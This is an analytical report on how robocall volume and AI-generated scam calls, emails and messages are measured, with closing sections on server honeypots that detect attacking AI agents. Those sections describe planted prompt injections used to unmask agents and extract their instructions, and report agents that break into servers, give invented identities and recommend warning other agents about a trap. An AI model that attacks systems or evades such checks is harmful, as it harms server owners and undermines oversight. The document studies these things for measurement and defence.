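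Prasad and colleagues argue that matching campaigns by their transcripts reveals much more overlap than matching caller IDs. This is true for Rraptor, where the Observatory had recorded the caller IDs behind 9.8% of all calls but nearly identical scripts for 18.2% of grouped calls. For the Observatory's calls, the two methods give almost the same result, 16.3% and 16.6%. Transcripts help more if the comparison allows for scripts that break off early.

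### Moving a blocklist to another source

Low overlap is a problem for call blocking. Prasad and colleagues estimated the largest share of calls that a list of caller IDs could block. For a list used at the honeypot that supplied its numbers, they assumed that software would let through the first call from each number and block every later one. Such a list would stop 42.6% of calls at one honeypot and 55.3% at the other, close to the reduction of up to 55% that Pandit and colleagues had estimated in 2018.

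The paper reports that repeat calls made up 42.6% of the Observatory's calls and 55.3% of Rraptor's, but it appears to have switched the two figures. Rraptor's 948,775 calls came from 544,129 numbers, so 404,646 of them, or 42.6%, were repeat calls.

Lists worked much less well at other sources:

| Source of the list | Calls to block | Most it could block |
|---|---|---|
| FTC complaints | Observatory | 21.1% |
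| Rraptor | Observatory | 16.3% |
| FTC complaints | Rraptor | 12.1% |
| Observatory | Rraptor | 9.8% |

Even these figures are too high, because they include calls made before the number was listed. The honeypots usually recorded a number before consumers reported it, so a list built from complaints would block fewer calls than the table indicates. A company that tests its blocklist only on its own customers' past calls could therefore greatly overestimate how well the list would protect anyone else.

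### FTC complaints as data

Every Do Not Call complaint must include the caller ID and the date. The consumer can also pick one of 16 subjects, but these are often uninformative. In complaints about numbers the honeypots had also recorded, the most common entries were "Other", "Dropped call or no message" and no subject at all. Prasad and colleagues suggest letting people upload voicemails so that researchers could group complaints by audio.

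The number of complaints is uncertain because two counts appear inconsistent. Prasad and colleagues downloaded about 1.35 million complaints covering 143 days in early 2024, while Altwlkany and colleagues cite an FTC total of 2.09 million for all of 2024. At an even pace, that total would imply only about 820,000 complaints in 143 days.

Duplicate records may explain part of the difference. The early 2024 download has 4.8 complaints per phone number, compared with 1.9 over the longer period from February 2020. The longer period should normally have more complaints per number, since people have more time to report each one.

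The number of complaints also depends on how willing people are to report calls. If consumers decide that complaining is pointless, the number falls even if they receive as many calls as before. Prasad and colleagues fitted a straight line to the daily complaint counts, and it falls by 1.5 complaints a day, or about 2,300 over the whole period. That would be a large drop from a daily average of 8,787, but the line explains only 0.5% of the variation in daily counts.

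### Estimating how many numbers robocallers use

Researchers could try to use the overlap between two honeypots to estimate how many numbers both missed. Biologists count animals with this method, called capture-recapture. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second sample. If a tenth of the second sample has marks, the first sample probably contained about a tenth of all the fish.

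The Lincoln-Petersen formula expresses this as *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the samples and *m* is the number of individuals in both. For the Observatory and Rraptor:

*N* = 151,937 × 544,129 / 15,692 ≈ 5.27 million

Together, the honeypots recorded 680,374 different numbers, so the estimate implies that they missed 87% of the numbers in use. If the method's assumptions held, random sampling error would be only about 80,000 either way at 95% confidence.

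The method assumes that individuals keep a recognisable identity, that the population stays the same, and that every individual has the same chance of ending up in a sample, whether or not the other sample includes it. These assumptions clearly don't hold here. Applying the formula to Rraptor and the FTC complaints for the same 143 days gives 7.2 million, and the difference from the other estimate is far too large for sampling error to explain.

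**Identity.** A robocaller who spoofs a new number for every call could call each of the two honeypots 100 times and leave 200 numbers with no match. This increases *n*₁ and *n*₂ but not *m*, so the estimate is far too high as a count of callers. Copying the first digits of the recipient's number has the same effect, because the honeypots have different numbers. Two robocallers may occasionally spoof the same bank's number and create a false match, which lowers the estimate, but this is probably rarer.

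The capture-recapture formula assumes a stable population, but robocallers constantly abandon numbers and start using new ones. Suppose they use 1,000 numbers at a time and replace them all every month, and each of two honeypots records a random 10% of each month's numbers. After five months, each honeypot has 500 numbers, of which about 50 are in both. The formula gives 500 × 500 / 50 = 5,000, which is the correct total for the five months but five times the number in use at any one time.

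The FTC data suggest that turnover is a serious problem here. The Observatory and the complaints give an estimate of 67.5 million numbers over 1,560 days. That period is 11 times as long as the 143 days above, and the estimate is 9 to 13 times as high, depending on which of the two estimates for the shorter period it is compared with.

The formula assumes that every phone number has an equal chance of being recorded. Numbers used for many calls are more likely to reach both honeypots, which makes the overlap, *m*, too large and the estimate too low. Suppose robocallers use 1,000 busy numbers, which each honeypot has a 50% chance of recording, and 9,000 quiet ones, which each has a 1% chance of recording. Each honeypot would record about 590 numbers, and about 251 would appear in both. The formula would give an estimate of 1,387 instead of 10,000.

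The blocklist test is evidence of this. If it covered the same 143 days, numbers recorded by both honeypots called Rraptor an average of 5.9 times, compared with 1.6 for the rest. Numbers that call only people on a stolen customer list cannot reach either honeypot, so the estimate leaves them out. A robocaller whose list includes only one honeypot's lines will never produce a match, which biases the estimate in the other direction.

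The overall direction of the bias is therefore unknown, and 5.3 million is neither an upper nor a lower limit. Counting campaigns instead of caller IDs would reduce the spoofing problem, but the number of matches would then depend on whose campaigns are counted. About 231 of the Observatory's campaigns matched a Rraptor campaign, while about 905 of Rraptor's matched an Observatory campaign, presumably because several Rraptor groups can match the same Observatory group. The formula gives about 106,000 campaigns if *m* is 231 and about 27,000 if *m* is 905.

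With three sources covering the same period, statisticians could estimate some of the dependence between them. They would need to know how many numbers appear in all three, but Prasad and colleagues report overlaps only for pairs.

### Whether robocalls are rising

Prasad and colleagues conclude that robocalls declined by 25% to 50% in the five years to May 2024. *Ringing in Your Fears 2025* (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025), a report from the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, seems to show the opposite. It reports 2.56 billion scam and telemarketing calls a month in 2025, up from 2.14 billion in 2024 and slightly above the 2019 average.

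Much of this conflict disappears when the periods match. The Observatory's data end before 2025, and the PIRG figures also show a fall between 2019 and 2024. If the 2019 average was just under 2.56 billion, the 2024 average was about 16% lower. YouMail, the call-blocking app company that supplied PIRG's data, also estimates total robocalls, including wanted ones such as appointment reminders. Its total fell by about 10%, from 58.5 billion in 2019 (National Consumer Law Center, 2022) to 52.8 billion in 2024 (Telecompetitor, *Robocalls drop month-over-month and year-over-year in January*, 2026).

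The definition of a robocall matters more for 2025. YouMail's total hardly changed, at 52.5 billion, while Altwlkany and colleagues report that scam and telemarketing calls rose by 15.6%. The same company's data could therefore be used to argue that robocalls were flat or that they rose by about a sixth. Altwlkany and colleagues describe both the 2.56 billion monthly average and the December total of 4.1 billion as covering all robocalls, but only the December figure does.

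They also treat the 2.56 billion as a full-year average, although it covers only January to September. A 15.6% rise from 2.14 billion would give a full-year average of about 2.47 billion a month. Since the nine-month figure only just exceeded the 2019 average, the full-year figure may not have exceeded it.

The increase in unwanted calls during 2025 is probably real, because complaints rose as well. Altwlkany and colleagues cite 2.12 million Do Not Call complaints in 2023, 2.09 million in 2024 and more than 2.6 million in 2025. Robocalls accounted for 52.7% of complaints in 2024 and 61.2% in 2025, so robocall complaints rose by roughly 45%. That is far more than the increase YouMail reported, but people may complain more readily when calls become more annoying or receive more publicity.

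YouMail's figures for 2026 suggest that the increase has since reversed:

| Month | All robocalls | Scam and telemarketing calls |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 4.4 billion | 2.7 billion |
| June 2026 | 4.25 billion | 2.02 billion |
| July 2026 | 4.35 billion | 2.13 billion |

Unwanted calls fell by about 25% between June 2025 and June 2026, to below the 2024 average. But total volume in July 2026 was the highest in a year and more than 15% above its October 2025 low, so a headline about that month could accurately report a rise. These call figures come from Telecompetitor's *Robocalls fall since May, up since last June* (2025), YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) and ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026). The average loss among people defrauded by phone rose while unwanted calls fell, from $3,690 in the first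 half of 2025, according to Murray and colleagues, to $3,973 a year later, according to WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026).

### Differences that remain

The Observatory's decline was much larger than YouMail's, and matching periods and definitions doesn't explain why. The Observatory's own totals suggest an even steeper fall than 25% to 50%. It received about 7,200 calls a day before November 2021, 3,450 a day from then on, and 2,400 a day in 2024, which is two-thirds below the first figure.

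These are totals for the whole honeypot, not rates per line. The 2020 study adjusted for changes in the number of lines, but the 2024 study reports no such adjustment. If the Observatory lost lines over the years, that could explain some or all of the decline. The Observatory may also have changed how it counts calls. The 2024 data imply about 3.3 million calls between April 2019 and mid-February 2020, while the 2020 study counted only 1.48 million over nearly the same months. The 2020 study removed automatic redials, which might explain the difference.

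YouMail has a different sampling problem because it records calls to its app's active users and extrapolates to the whole country. People who install a call-blocking app may get more unwanted calls than others, and changes in the mix of users can make the estimate unstable. In YouMail's *Robocall Index*, estimated monthly volume rises from 683 million in October 2015 to 2.25 billion in January 2016. Robocalls could have tripled in three months, but a change in YouMail's users or method seems more likely.

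Both trends could also be correct for the phones they cover. If robocallers stopped dialling at random and bought more lists of active numbers, calls to a honeypot would fall faster than calls to app users. Researchers could test this by comparing recently given-up numbers with numbers unused for years. A faster fall in calls to the long-unused numbers would suggest that callers had changed how they choose targets.

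Rates per phone are no easier to reconcile. Altwlkany and colleagues derive a rate of 7.5 calls per person per month from the 2.56 billion, about twice the 2020 honeypot's rate per line. The units might explain part of the gap, since many people have more than one line and a rate per line would be lower than a rate per person. The different years don't explain it, because PIRG's average for 2019 was almost as high as its figure for 2025.

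The honeypot rates differ from each other far more than YouMail's estimate differs from the 2020 study's. Altwlkany and colleagues' US rate was over 20 times the 2020 rate, and YouMail's estimate falls between the two. Given this spread, it would be unwise to treat the rough match between YouMail and the 2020 study as confirmation of either.

### Making sources comparable

Comparing shares before totals avoids some of these problems. A honeypot that doubles its lines will probably record about twice as many calls, but the share of calls that are signed should change little if the new lines resemble the old ones. Sources still need to define their categories the same way for their shares to be comparable. Nomorobo estimates that 13 million of the 86 million unwanted robocalls it blocked in 2025, or 15%, were attempts to steal money. YouMail put the scam share of all robocalls at 42% to 46%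 in 2019–2021, according to the National Consumer Law Center. Nomorobo's figure excludes wanted calls, which should make its percentage higher, if anything. The two companies therefore probably classify scams differently or protect customers who receive different calls.

To measure a trend, researchers should follow a fixed panel of phone lines and report calls per line. The Observatory's operators could do this with existing data by recalculating the trend using only lines that were active for all five years. But robocallers may gradually stop calling lines that never answer. Adding a small group of new lines each year would show whether the old ones had become less attractive to callers.

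Publishing the method and the underlying counts also lets outsiders find mistakes. Readers can tell from Prasad and colleagues' tables that the blocklist results for the two honeypots were probably switched, even though confidentiality agreements prevent the team from sharing its raw data. The team describes industry methods as proprietary and opaque. YouMail could make its index much easier to check, without releasing anyone's call records, by publishing its monthly number of active users, how it scales up their calls and how it decides which calls are scams.

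## Estimating how much scam traffic is AI-generated

Call totals from honeypots, carriers and apps do not show how many callers use AI. To estimate this, researchers can run recordings or messages through a detector and count how many it flags as AI-generated. A detector is software that classifies a voice or text as human or AI-generated. The estimate depends heavily on how often the detector makes mistakes.

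### Hiya's honeypot calls

Hiya, which sells call protection to carriers and consumers, has published one such estimate for phone calls. It ran its own voice detector on calls to its US honeypots between 10 January and 20 March 2025. Of the 8,455 calls with enough speech to analyse, the detector classified 25% (about 2,100) as containing AI-generated audio. Hiya looked more closely at some of the flagged calls. It judged 55% of these to be fraud and 35% to be legal nuisance calls, while the rest were wrong numbers or had no clear purpose.

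These figures come from a vendor whose product is meant to solve the problem they describe. Hiya does not state how many flagged calls it examined, how it chose them or how often the detector is wrong on calls like these. It called this its first measurement and planned to monitor whether deepfake scams were increasing, but it does not appear to have published a second.

Hiya also concludes that calls with AI voices are significantly more likely to be fraudulent, but it gives no fraud rate for the other 75% of calls. If the calls Hiya examined were typical, AI-voiced fraud alone made up about 14% of its sample. That is nearly as much as Nomorobo's 15% for all scams, so the two companies probably define scams differently. Hiya's percentage also leaves out calls with little speech. Some of these may come from AI agents that wait for the other person to talk, which only an interactive honeypot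 would record properly.

### Correcting for detector errors

A detector's flags include some human voices and miss some AI ones. Let *p* be the true share of AI calls, *q* the share that the detector flags, *Se* its sensitivity and *Sp* its specificity. The flagged calls consist of the AI calls it catches and the human calls it gets wrong:

*q* = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*)

Solving for *p* gives the true share:

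*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For Hiya's 25%, it gives the following results:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated true share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 24.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.985 | 25.1% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 22.2% |
| 0.865 | 0.865 | 15.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 8.3% |
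| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0% |

The sampling error is small by comparison. If the 8,455 calls were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.9 percentage points. But calls in one campaign usually share a recording, so the detector will tend to flag all of them or none. If every campaign had eight calls, roughly the average in Prasad and colleagues' 2024 study, the margin would grow to about 2.6 points. That is still much smaller than the gap between a detector that is right 95% of the time and one that is right 80% of the time, which collecting more calls would not narrow.

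Tests of voice detectors have produced results across this whole range. Researchers often report an equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses AI voices as often as it wrongly flags human ones. *VoiceWukong* tested 12 detectors on more than 400,000 English and Chinese deepfake samples, some altered in ways that occur in real use. The best detector had an equal error rate of 13.5% (the fourth row of the table), and all the others exceeded 20%.

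Some commercial products do much better. Biometric Update's *Aurigin AI shows top-tier audio deepfake detection accuracy in new benchmark* reports that Aurigin's detector wrongly flagged 1.5% of human voices and missed 5% of AI ones, as in the second row. Hiya reports that its own system has the lowest average equal error rate across the 14 test sets of a public leaderboard.

But good results on test sets may not carry over to phone calls. *VoiceCloneDetection Abstract*, which a detector's developers submitted to the FTC, describes a system that had the lowest equal error rate of any single system on a standard 2019 test. On 17 other sets of recordings, its error rate averaged 36.32%. Hiya's detector must have done better than that on its honeypot calls, of which it flagged 25%. Assuming it flags AI voices more often than human ones, it wrongly flagged at most 25% of the human voices, so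 its specificity was at least 0.75.

Detector updates would also make it hard to measure a trend. When NPR (2024) tested several detectors, it told one company which software had produced the AI clips. The company then released an updated version that caught most of the clips but misidentified more real voices. If Hiya's detector had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 in 2025, and an update changed these to 0.98 and 0.90, the flagged share of the same calls would rise from 25% to about 30%. A company that publishes yearly figures should therefore also run each new version on the old recordings.

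### What counts as an AI voice

Even a perfect detector would need a definition of AI-generated audio. Text-to-speech software was reading out phone messages long before generative AI, and a detector trained to separate synthetic voices from human ones may flag both older text-to-speech and newer AI-generated voices. If many robocallers were already using the older software, a rise in flagged calls would not necessarily mean that more of them had adopted generative AI.

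Accent conversion is another borderline case. Hiya lists the removal of foreign accents among scammers' uses of AI. In such a call, a person can still do all the listening and talking, while software changes only the pronunciation. That may make the scam more convincing, but it does not let the scammer call more people at once, as an AI agent would.

A call may also be only partly synthetic. Hiya says the technology behind its detector needs just 1.5 seconds of audio, so a short synthetic greeting might put a call in the AI category even if a human then takes over.

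Phone lines make all of these distinctions harder. A traditional line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, and compression removes more detail. This can erase the subtle traces of an AI voice or make a human voice sound artificial. Background noise also makes detection harder, and Hiya has modified its detector to handle it.

Running Hiya's detector on old honeypot recordings could help with several of these problems. The Robocall Observatory has recorded calls since April 2019, when convincing AI voices were much less widely available. If the detector flagged 15% of the 2019 calls, most of the 25% it flagged for 2025 would probably be older text-to-speech or false positives. If it flagged 1%, the 2025 figure would be much stronger evidence of AI voices. This comparison would not require knowing which recordings were synthetic.

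### LLM-written email

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that the security company Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. The researchers assumed that people had written all the emails from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so any of those that a detector flagged counted as a false positive.

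The team ran three existing methods for detecting LLM text, and also tested them on a varied set of emails they had generated with LLMs. All three showed a steady increase in LLM-written email after ChatGPT's release. Using the most precise method, the team estimated that LLMs had generated at least 51% of spam by April 2025. For business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee to transfer money, the figure was at least 14%.

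The "at least" follows from the formula above. If a detector almost never flags human text, the true share is the flagged share divided by the sensitivity, so it can't be lower than the flagged share. With a sensitivity of 80%, for example, a flagged share of 51% would mean LLMs wrote about 64% of spam.

False positives would matter more for business email compromise than for spam. If the detector's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, the spam estimate would stay at 51%, because missed LLM emails and false alarms would nearly cancel out. The estimate for business email compromise would fall from 14% to 10%. False positives distort estimates severely when the target is very rare, as AI agents are among the attackers of a server.

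This is much stronger evidence than Hiya's 25%, but the calibration has limits. The false-positive rate comes from emails written in 2022. If people have since picked up phrases from chatbots, a detector may wrongly flag more human emails in 2025 than in 2022. The sensitivity estimate depends on how closely the researchers' own LLM emails resemble those of real attackers, who may use other models or prompts.

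The sample also includes only emails that Barracuda caught. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) suggests that better grammar and a more formal style help emails get past filters. If so, LLM-written emails may be more common among the emails it missed. Most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

The 51% figure is the share of spam that is AI-generated, which may differ from the share of spammers who use AI. Attackers use LLMs to produce many versions of the same message, apparently to find out which wording gets past filters and attracts the most clicks. A few prolific spammers who switched to LLMs could raise the share of AI-generated spam considerably.

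The large gap between spam and business email compromise makes sense, since someone who writes a few carefully targeted emails saves less time by automating them than someone who sends millions. The detector may also contribute to the gap by missing more AI-generated payment requests, since these can be very short and short texts give it less evidence.

The line between "LLM-generated" and human-written is blurry for email too. Hao and colleagues found evidence that attackers use LLMs to polish their emails, and a detector can't reliably tell an email written by an LLM from a human draft that an LLM heavily corrected. The LLM-written emails conveyed about as much urgency as the human ones, so Barracuda concluded that attackers were mainly improving their language rather than changing their tactics. Hao gives the same interpretation in Wang (2025), *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails,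 Columbia Engineering Research Finds*.

The result lost much of this detail as it spread. *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025), a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, extends the finding to the whole world and to malicious email in general, although the share for business email compromise was only 14%. The April 2025 spam figure is also getting old, but MIT Technology Review was still citing it in February 2026, as Barracuda (2026) noted.

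### Text messages and scam websites

No one appears to have published a comparable estimate for text messages. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of mobile messaging scams that people had posted on Reddit, found a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 in scams that try to get the recipient to reply. The rise coincided with both the spread of ChatGPT and the growing availability of ready-made phishing kits. An LLM would be useful for keeping such conversations going, but the study reports that it can't distinguish human text from LLM text or measure how much LLMs contributed.

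Netcraft's *Scam Sites at Scale* reported growing use of LLM-generated text on scam websites between March and August 2024, particularly in fake online shops. Netcraft, which sells protection against online fraud, looked for signs of LLM use in product descriptions and other text. A count based on obvious signs misses scammers who edit the text, so it is at best a minimum. The count could also fall as scammers learn to clean up their text, even if more of them use LLMs.

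### Surveys about deepfake calls

Surveys ask people whether they have encountered an AI scam, but most people have no way to check. In Hiya's *State of the Call 2026* (2026), one in four Americans said they had received a deepfake voice call in the past 12 months. Another 24% were not sure they could tell a deepfake call from a real one. Hiya adds the two groups together and says that nearly half the population has encountered AI voice fraud or cannot recognise it, but the second group's answers are not evidence that any such call took place.

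The survey's one in four is a share of people, while the 25% from Hiya's honeypot is a share of calls, so the first does not confirm the second. The two figures also seem to concern different types of call. Hiya's *AI is making voice fraud worse both in volume and in targeting* describes a deepfake call as one that clones the voice of someone the victim recognises. An unused honeypot number has no owner whose relatives a scammer could imitate, so most AI calls to the honeypot would not meet that description.

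*Deepfake phone calls*, from the British consumer group Which?, states in its headline that AI powers a quarter of UK scam calls, but the article cites an earlier Hiya survey in which a quarter of UK consumers said they had received a deepfake call. The survey figure is a share of people, not of calls. Suppose 100 people each get 50 scam calls a year, and 25 of those people get one deepfake call among their 50. A quarter of the people have then received a deepfake call, but only 0.5% of the calls are deepfakes.

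Hiya's surveys do not show an increase in the United States either. In January 2025, 31% of US consumers reported a deepfake call, according to BetaNews' *Deepfake fraud calls target consumer cash*. The survey that found one in four took place between December 2025 and January 2026, according to Telecompetitor's *Trust in phone calls declines as AI voice scams spread*. If each of the six countries had around 2,000 respondents, a six-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Deepfake calls may have become less common, but a change in the question's wording or in who answered could also explain the drop.

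Other companies have found similarly high numbers. In Truecaller's *AI Scams Are Breaking the Way America Talks* (2026), 29.7% of 1,614 US adults said they had received a deepfake call imitating a relative, celebrity or public figure. Credit One Bank's *AI financial scams have already reached 2 out of 5 US consumers* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 adults about a wider range of suspicious contacts.

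Truecaller's survey also found that 24.8% of adults had lost money, apparently within the past year. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) reports 6% for 2025, based on a survey of 5,173 adults from a panel that Gallup recruits by random sampling. The questions differ, but the fourfold gap is a good reason to be cautious about Truecaller's other percentages.

Gallup also asked the 472 people who said that a scam had cost their household money in 2025 about AI, and 12% reported that the scam included AI or a deepfake. Sampling error alone would put the share between about 9% and 15%. Gallup cautions that victims may find AI difficult to detect, so some will have missed it. Others may have blamed AI for a scam that didn't use it.

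The 12% is more than five times the 2.2% of FBI complaints tagged as AI-related, probably in part because Gallup asked every victim about AI. Victims also reported only 13% of the scams in Gallup's survey to the FTC or federal law enforcement, so the FBI hears from a small and probably unusual group of victims.

Scams involving AI may cost more or less than the average scam, so multiplying the 12% share of scams by Gallup's estimate of $68 billion in total losses does not justify attributing $8 billion to AI. The total is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from $33 billion to $114 billion.

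Victims' beliefs about whether a scammer used AI may depend on how much they lost. Hiya's *AI Deepfake Fraud Calls Dominate Q4 Scams, Costing Consumers Millions* reports that losses above $6,000 were more common among victims of deepfake calls than among victims of traditional phone scams. Deepfakes may be more effective, but someone who lost a large sum may be more inclined to think that only AI could have fooled them. Asking victims why they believed the scammer had used AI would help. A victim who later learned that their grandson had never called has better evidence than one who thought the voice sounded odd.

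Incident databases can record these beliefs as facts. The OECD's *Global Surge in AI-Driven Deepfake Scams* (2025), another machine-written entry, treats Hiya's report as evidence that AI voice scams had caused actual financial harm. A count of the entries in such a database may therefore include survey answers as well as documented cases.

### AI-generated content and harm

Suppose a spammer sends a million emails a month and defrauds 100 people. If he starts using an LLM to write the emails, and the number of emails and victims stays the same, the AI-generated share of his spam rises from zero to 100% but the harm doesn't change. Detectors can't measure the harm caused by AI, which is the difference between what victims lose and what they would have lost without it.

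*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* tested phishing emails on 7,700 participants. Emails that an LLM had tailored to each recipient, using information from web searches, got almost three times as many clicks as generic emails, whether humans or LLMs had written the generic ones. Having an LLM write a message therefore seems to matter much less than using it to personalise the message.

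Few attackers seem to have personalised their emails. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* examined real phishing emails reported to the Anti-Phishing Working Group and found personalisation in only 8.6% of those it classified as targeted attacks, compared with 75% to 92% of the emails generated with LLMs for the study. Some of the real emails were sent before LLMs were widely available, so the current share could be higher. Still, measuring personalisation would probably reveal more about how dangerous phishing emails are than measuring whether people or LLMs wrote them.

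AI can also increase harm by making good scams cheap enough to send in far greater numbers. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) found that fully automated emails had a 54% success rate, the same as emails by human experts. It estimated that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. To detect this kind of harm, researchers would need to measure the volume of targeted phishing as well as its AI-generated share.

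In longer conversations, AI may be more persuasive than people. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2026) studied romance-baiting scams, in which criminals build a relationship before asking for money, and found that scam organisations already use LLMs widely. In a week-long experiment, participants complied with 46% of an LLM agent's requests, compared with 18% of human operators' requests. Popular safety filters detected none of the romance-baiting dialogues. An estimate based on such filters would therefore miss a type of fraud in which AI might make a large difference.

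To estimate the harm from AI, researchers could link scam campaigns to the same group through bank accounts or callback numbers, and use detectors to find out when each group began using AI. They could then compare the change in victims' losses after a group switched with the change over the same period for similar groups that had not yet switched. Early adopters may be more ambitious criminals whose takings were already growing, so the comparison would need several months of data from before the switch. It would also require cooperation between banks, which have the payment records, and security companies, which have the messages.

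## Server honeypots that detect attacking AI agents

A honeypot can test a visitor during an attack, whereas a detector judges an email or a recording afterwards. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, used a honeypot to look for AI agents among the programs that constantly try to break into servers. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) reported 8,130,731 attempts in about three months, eight of which may have come from agents. The count of eight is a useful early baseline, but it is so small and uncertain that it shows little more than that such agents were rare among the honeypot's visitors.

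### How Palisade tests its visitors

The honeypot imitates a server that accepts logins over SSH, the standard protocol for controlling a computer remotely with typed commands. Reworr and Volkov adapted Cowrie, an existing SSH honeypot, and ran it on 10 internet addresses in several countries. They also gave it domain names that suggested government defence systems and had it listed in Shodan and Censys, two search engines for internet-connected machines. The number of visitors therefore depends partly on how the honeypot is advertised, as it does with seeded phone numbers.

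Most visitors are scripts that run the same commands on every server. The honeypot looks for agents among them as follows:

1. It displays a prompt injection, which is text placed where a model will read it in order to make the model follow it as an instruction. The text appears in the login message, in the output of common commands and in files. One version mentions a secret command that requires the name of the first US president.
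2. A script can't understand the text and carries on. A visitor who enters the command with "Washington" has understood it, so Palisade counts the visitor as a potential agent.
3. The honeypot then tries to obtain the visitor's original instructions, for example by requesting a poem about its purpose on the server.
4. Palisade checks how quickly the visitor replied. In its tests, agents running on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. A visitor who both follows the planted text and replies quickly counts as a confirmed agent.

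The honeypot uses planted text to tell models from scripts and reply times to tell models from people. Reply times alone would not identify agents, because most scripts also replied within 1.7 seconds. One detected visitor passed both tests, with a median reply time of 1.7 seconds. Another followed the planted text but often took more than 10 seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person.

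The time limit may be too short for newer agents. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), a later study of honeypots for agents, includes the log of an attack by an agent running on the model Kimi-K3. The agent took roughly 3 to 9 seconds between replies. A fixed limit of 1.7 seconds would have classified it as human, even though a person would have taken longer to write each of its short replies. A time limit should depend on how much the visitor has to write.

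### What eight detections can establish

Eight detections in 8.13 million attempts is about one per million. The count would vary by chance even if the test were perfect. If agents arrive independently and at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the 95% interval for the average count is 3.5 to 15.8. An average of 3.5 would produce eight or more detections 2.5% of the time, and an average of 15.8 would produce eight or fewer equally often. Dividing by the number of attempts gives a rate of 0.4 to 1.9 per million.

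Even a large change is hard to recognise with counts this small. If Palisade had found 16 potential agents in the next 8.13 million attempts, double the original 8, the increase would not have been statistically significant. With a constant rate, 24 detections across two equal periods would split at least as unevenly as 16 to 8 about 15% of the time.

False alarms are a bigger problem. A test that wrongly flagged one ordinary attempt in a million would have a specificity of 99.9999%, far better than any voice or text detector. It would still produce about eight false alarms in 8.13 million attempts, which could account for the whole result even if no agents had attacked. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one in 10 million, Palisade would need to run the test on about 30 million attempts known not to come from agents and get no false alarms. Old server logs can't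 be used for this because those servers had no planted text for visitors to answer.

Scripts probably cause far fewer than one false alarm per million attempts, at least on the question about the president, because a program that copies text back to the server would not produce "Washington". People are a more likely source, since a curious attacker or researcher can easily type the answer. The number of false alarms would then depend on how many people visited the honeypot, which is unknown, and hardly at all on the total of eight million attempts.

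Another reason attempts are a poor denominator is that one script can make thousands of them. Suppose 990 attackers use scripts that make 10,000 attempts each, and 10 use agents that make one attempt each. Agents then account for about one attempt in a million but one attacker in a hundred. By December 2025, a single address had made 156,368 attempts on Palisade's honeypot, and the ten busiest addresses had made nearly 5% of the total. If the operators of those ten addresses had switched off their scripts, the share of attempts made by agents would have risen even if no one had started using an agent.

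A better denominator would be the number of separate visitors who got far enough to receive the planted text. The honeypot would still miss some AI-assisted attacks. An agent may run an ordinary scanning tool and read only a summary of the results, so the text never reaches the model. Other agents read the text and ignore it. If all eight detections are genuine, they are therefore a lower bound on the number of agents that visited. If the planted text worked on one agent in five, for example, eight detections would imply about 40 agents, or five per million attempts.

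### Palisade's counts during 2025

Palisade continued to publish totals after the paper. The security vendor Dropzone AI reported an intermediate reading, and Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, the project's online dashboard, had the December 2025 figures:

| Reading | Attempts | Potential agents | Confirmed agents | Potential agents per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 8,130,731 | 8 | – | 0.98 |
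| Later in 2025 | 12.4 million | 9 | 3 | 0.73 |
| December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 | 0.84 |

The size of the apparent decline in potential agents during 2025 depends on whether they are counted per month or per attempt. Between the first three months and the rest of the year, the monthly average fell by nearly 80%, from about 2.7 to 0.6, but the number per million attempts fell by only 28%. The two figures differ because the honeypot received about as many attempts in the first three months as in the rest of the year.

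Neither figure is good evidence of a decline. The 14 detections came from only seven addresses, three of which produced ten of them. Two of those three addresses are almost consecutive, so they may belong to the same person. Repeated visits by one person are not independent events, so the true uncertainty is larger than the Poisson interval. A handful of people trying out the honeypot could have produced most of the detections.

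These readings also end in December 2025. Criminals began using agents much more openly in the second half of 2026, so the readings can't show how many of those agents a similar honeypot would catch.

### Models that recognise planted text

Developers train their models to resist prompt injection because criminals use it against ordinary users' agents. The same training makes honeypots such as Palisade's less sensitive. Pasquini and colleagues tested this by having five 2026 models attack a fake server. A message planted on the server, in a style that had worked well for Reworr and Volkov, asked the agent to report its model and harness (the software around the model).

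No agent gave its true model name in any of the 30 runs, and every agent recognised the planted message as a prompt injection during the attack. In 12 of the 21 runs that the researchers could analyse for suspicion, the agent called the server a honeypot or trap because of the message. The agents kept attacking but reported their suspicion to their operators, and one recommended warning other agents about the server. A planted message can therefore fail to identify the agent and also spoil the honeypot for later measurements.

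Planted text may still work for Palisade's purpose, which requires only a reaction that a script couldn't produce, not a truthful name. The agents sent 27 replies to the address in the message, mostly empty or with invented names. But attacking agents probe many different addresses, so an empty reply is weaker evidence of a language model than the correct name of a president.

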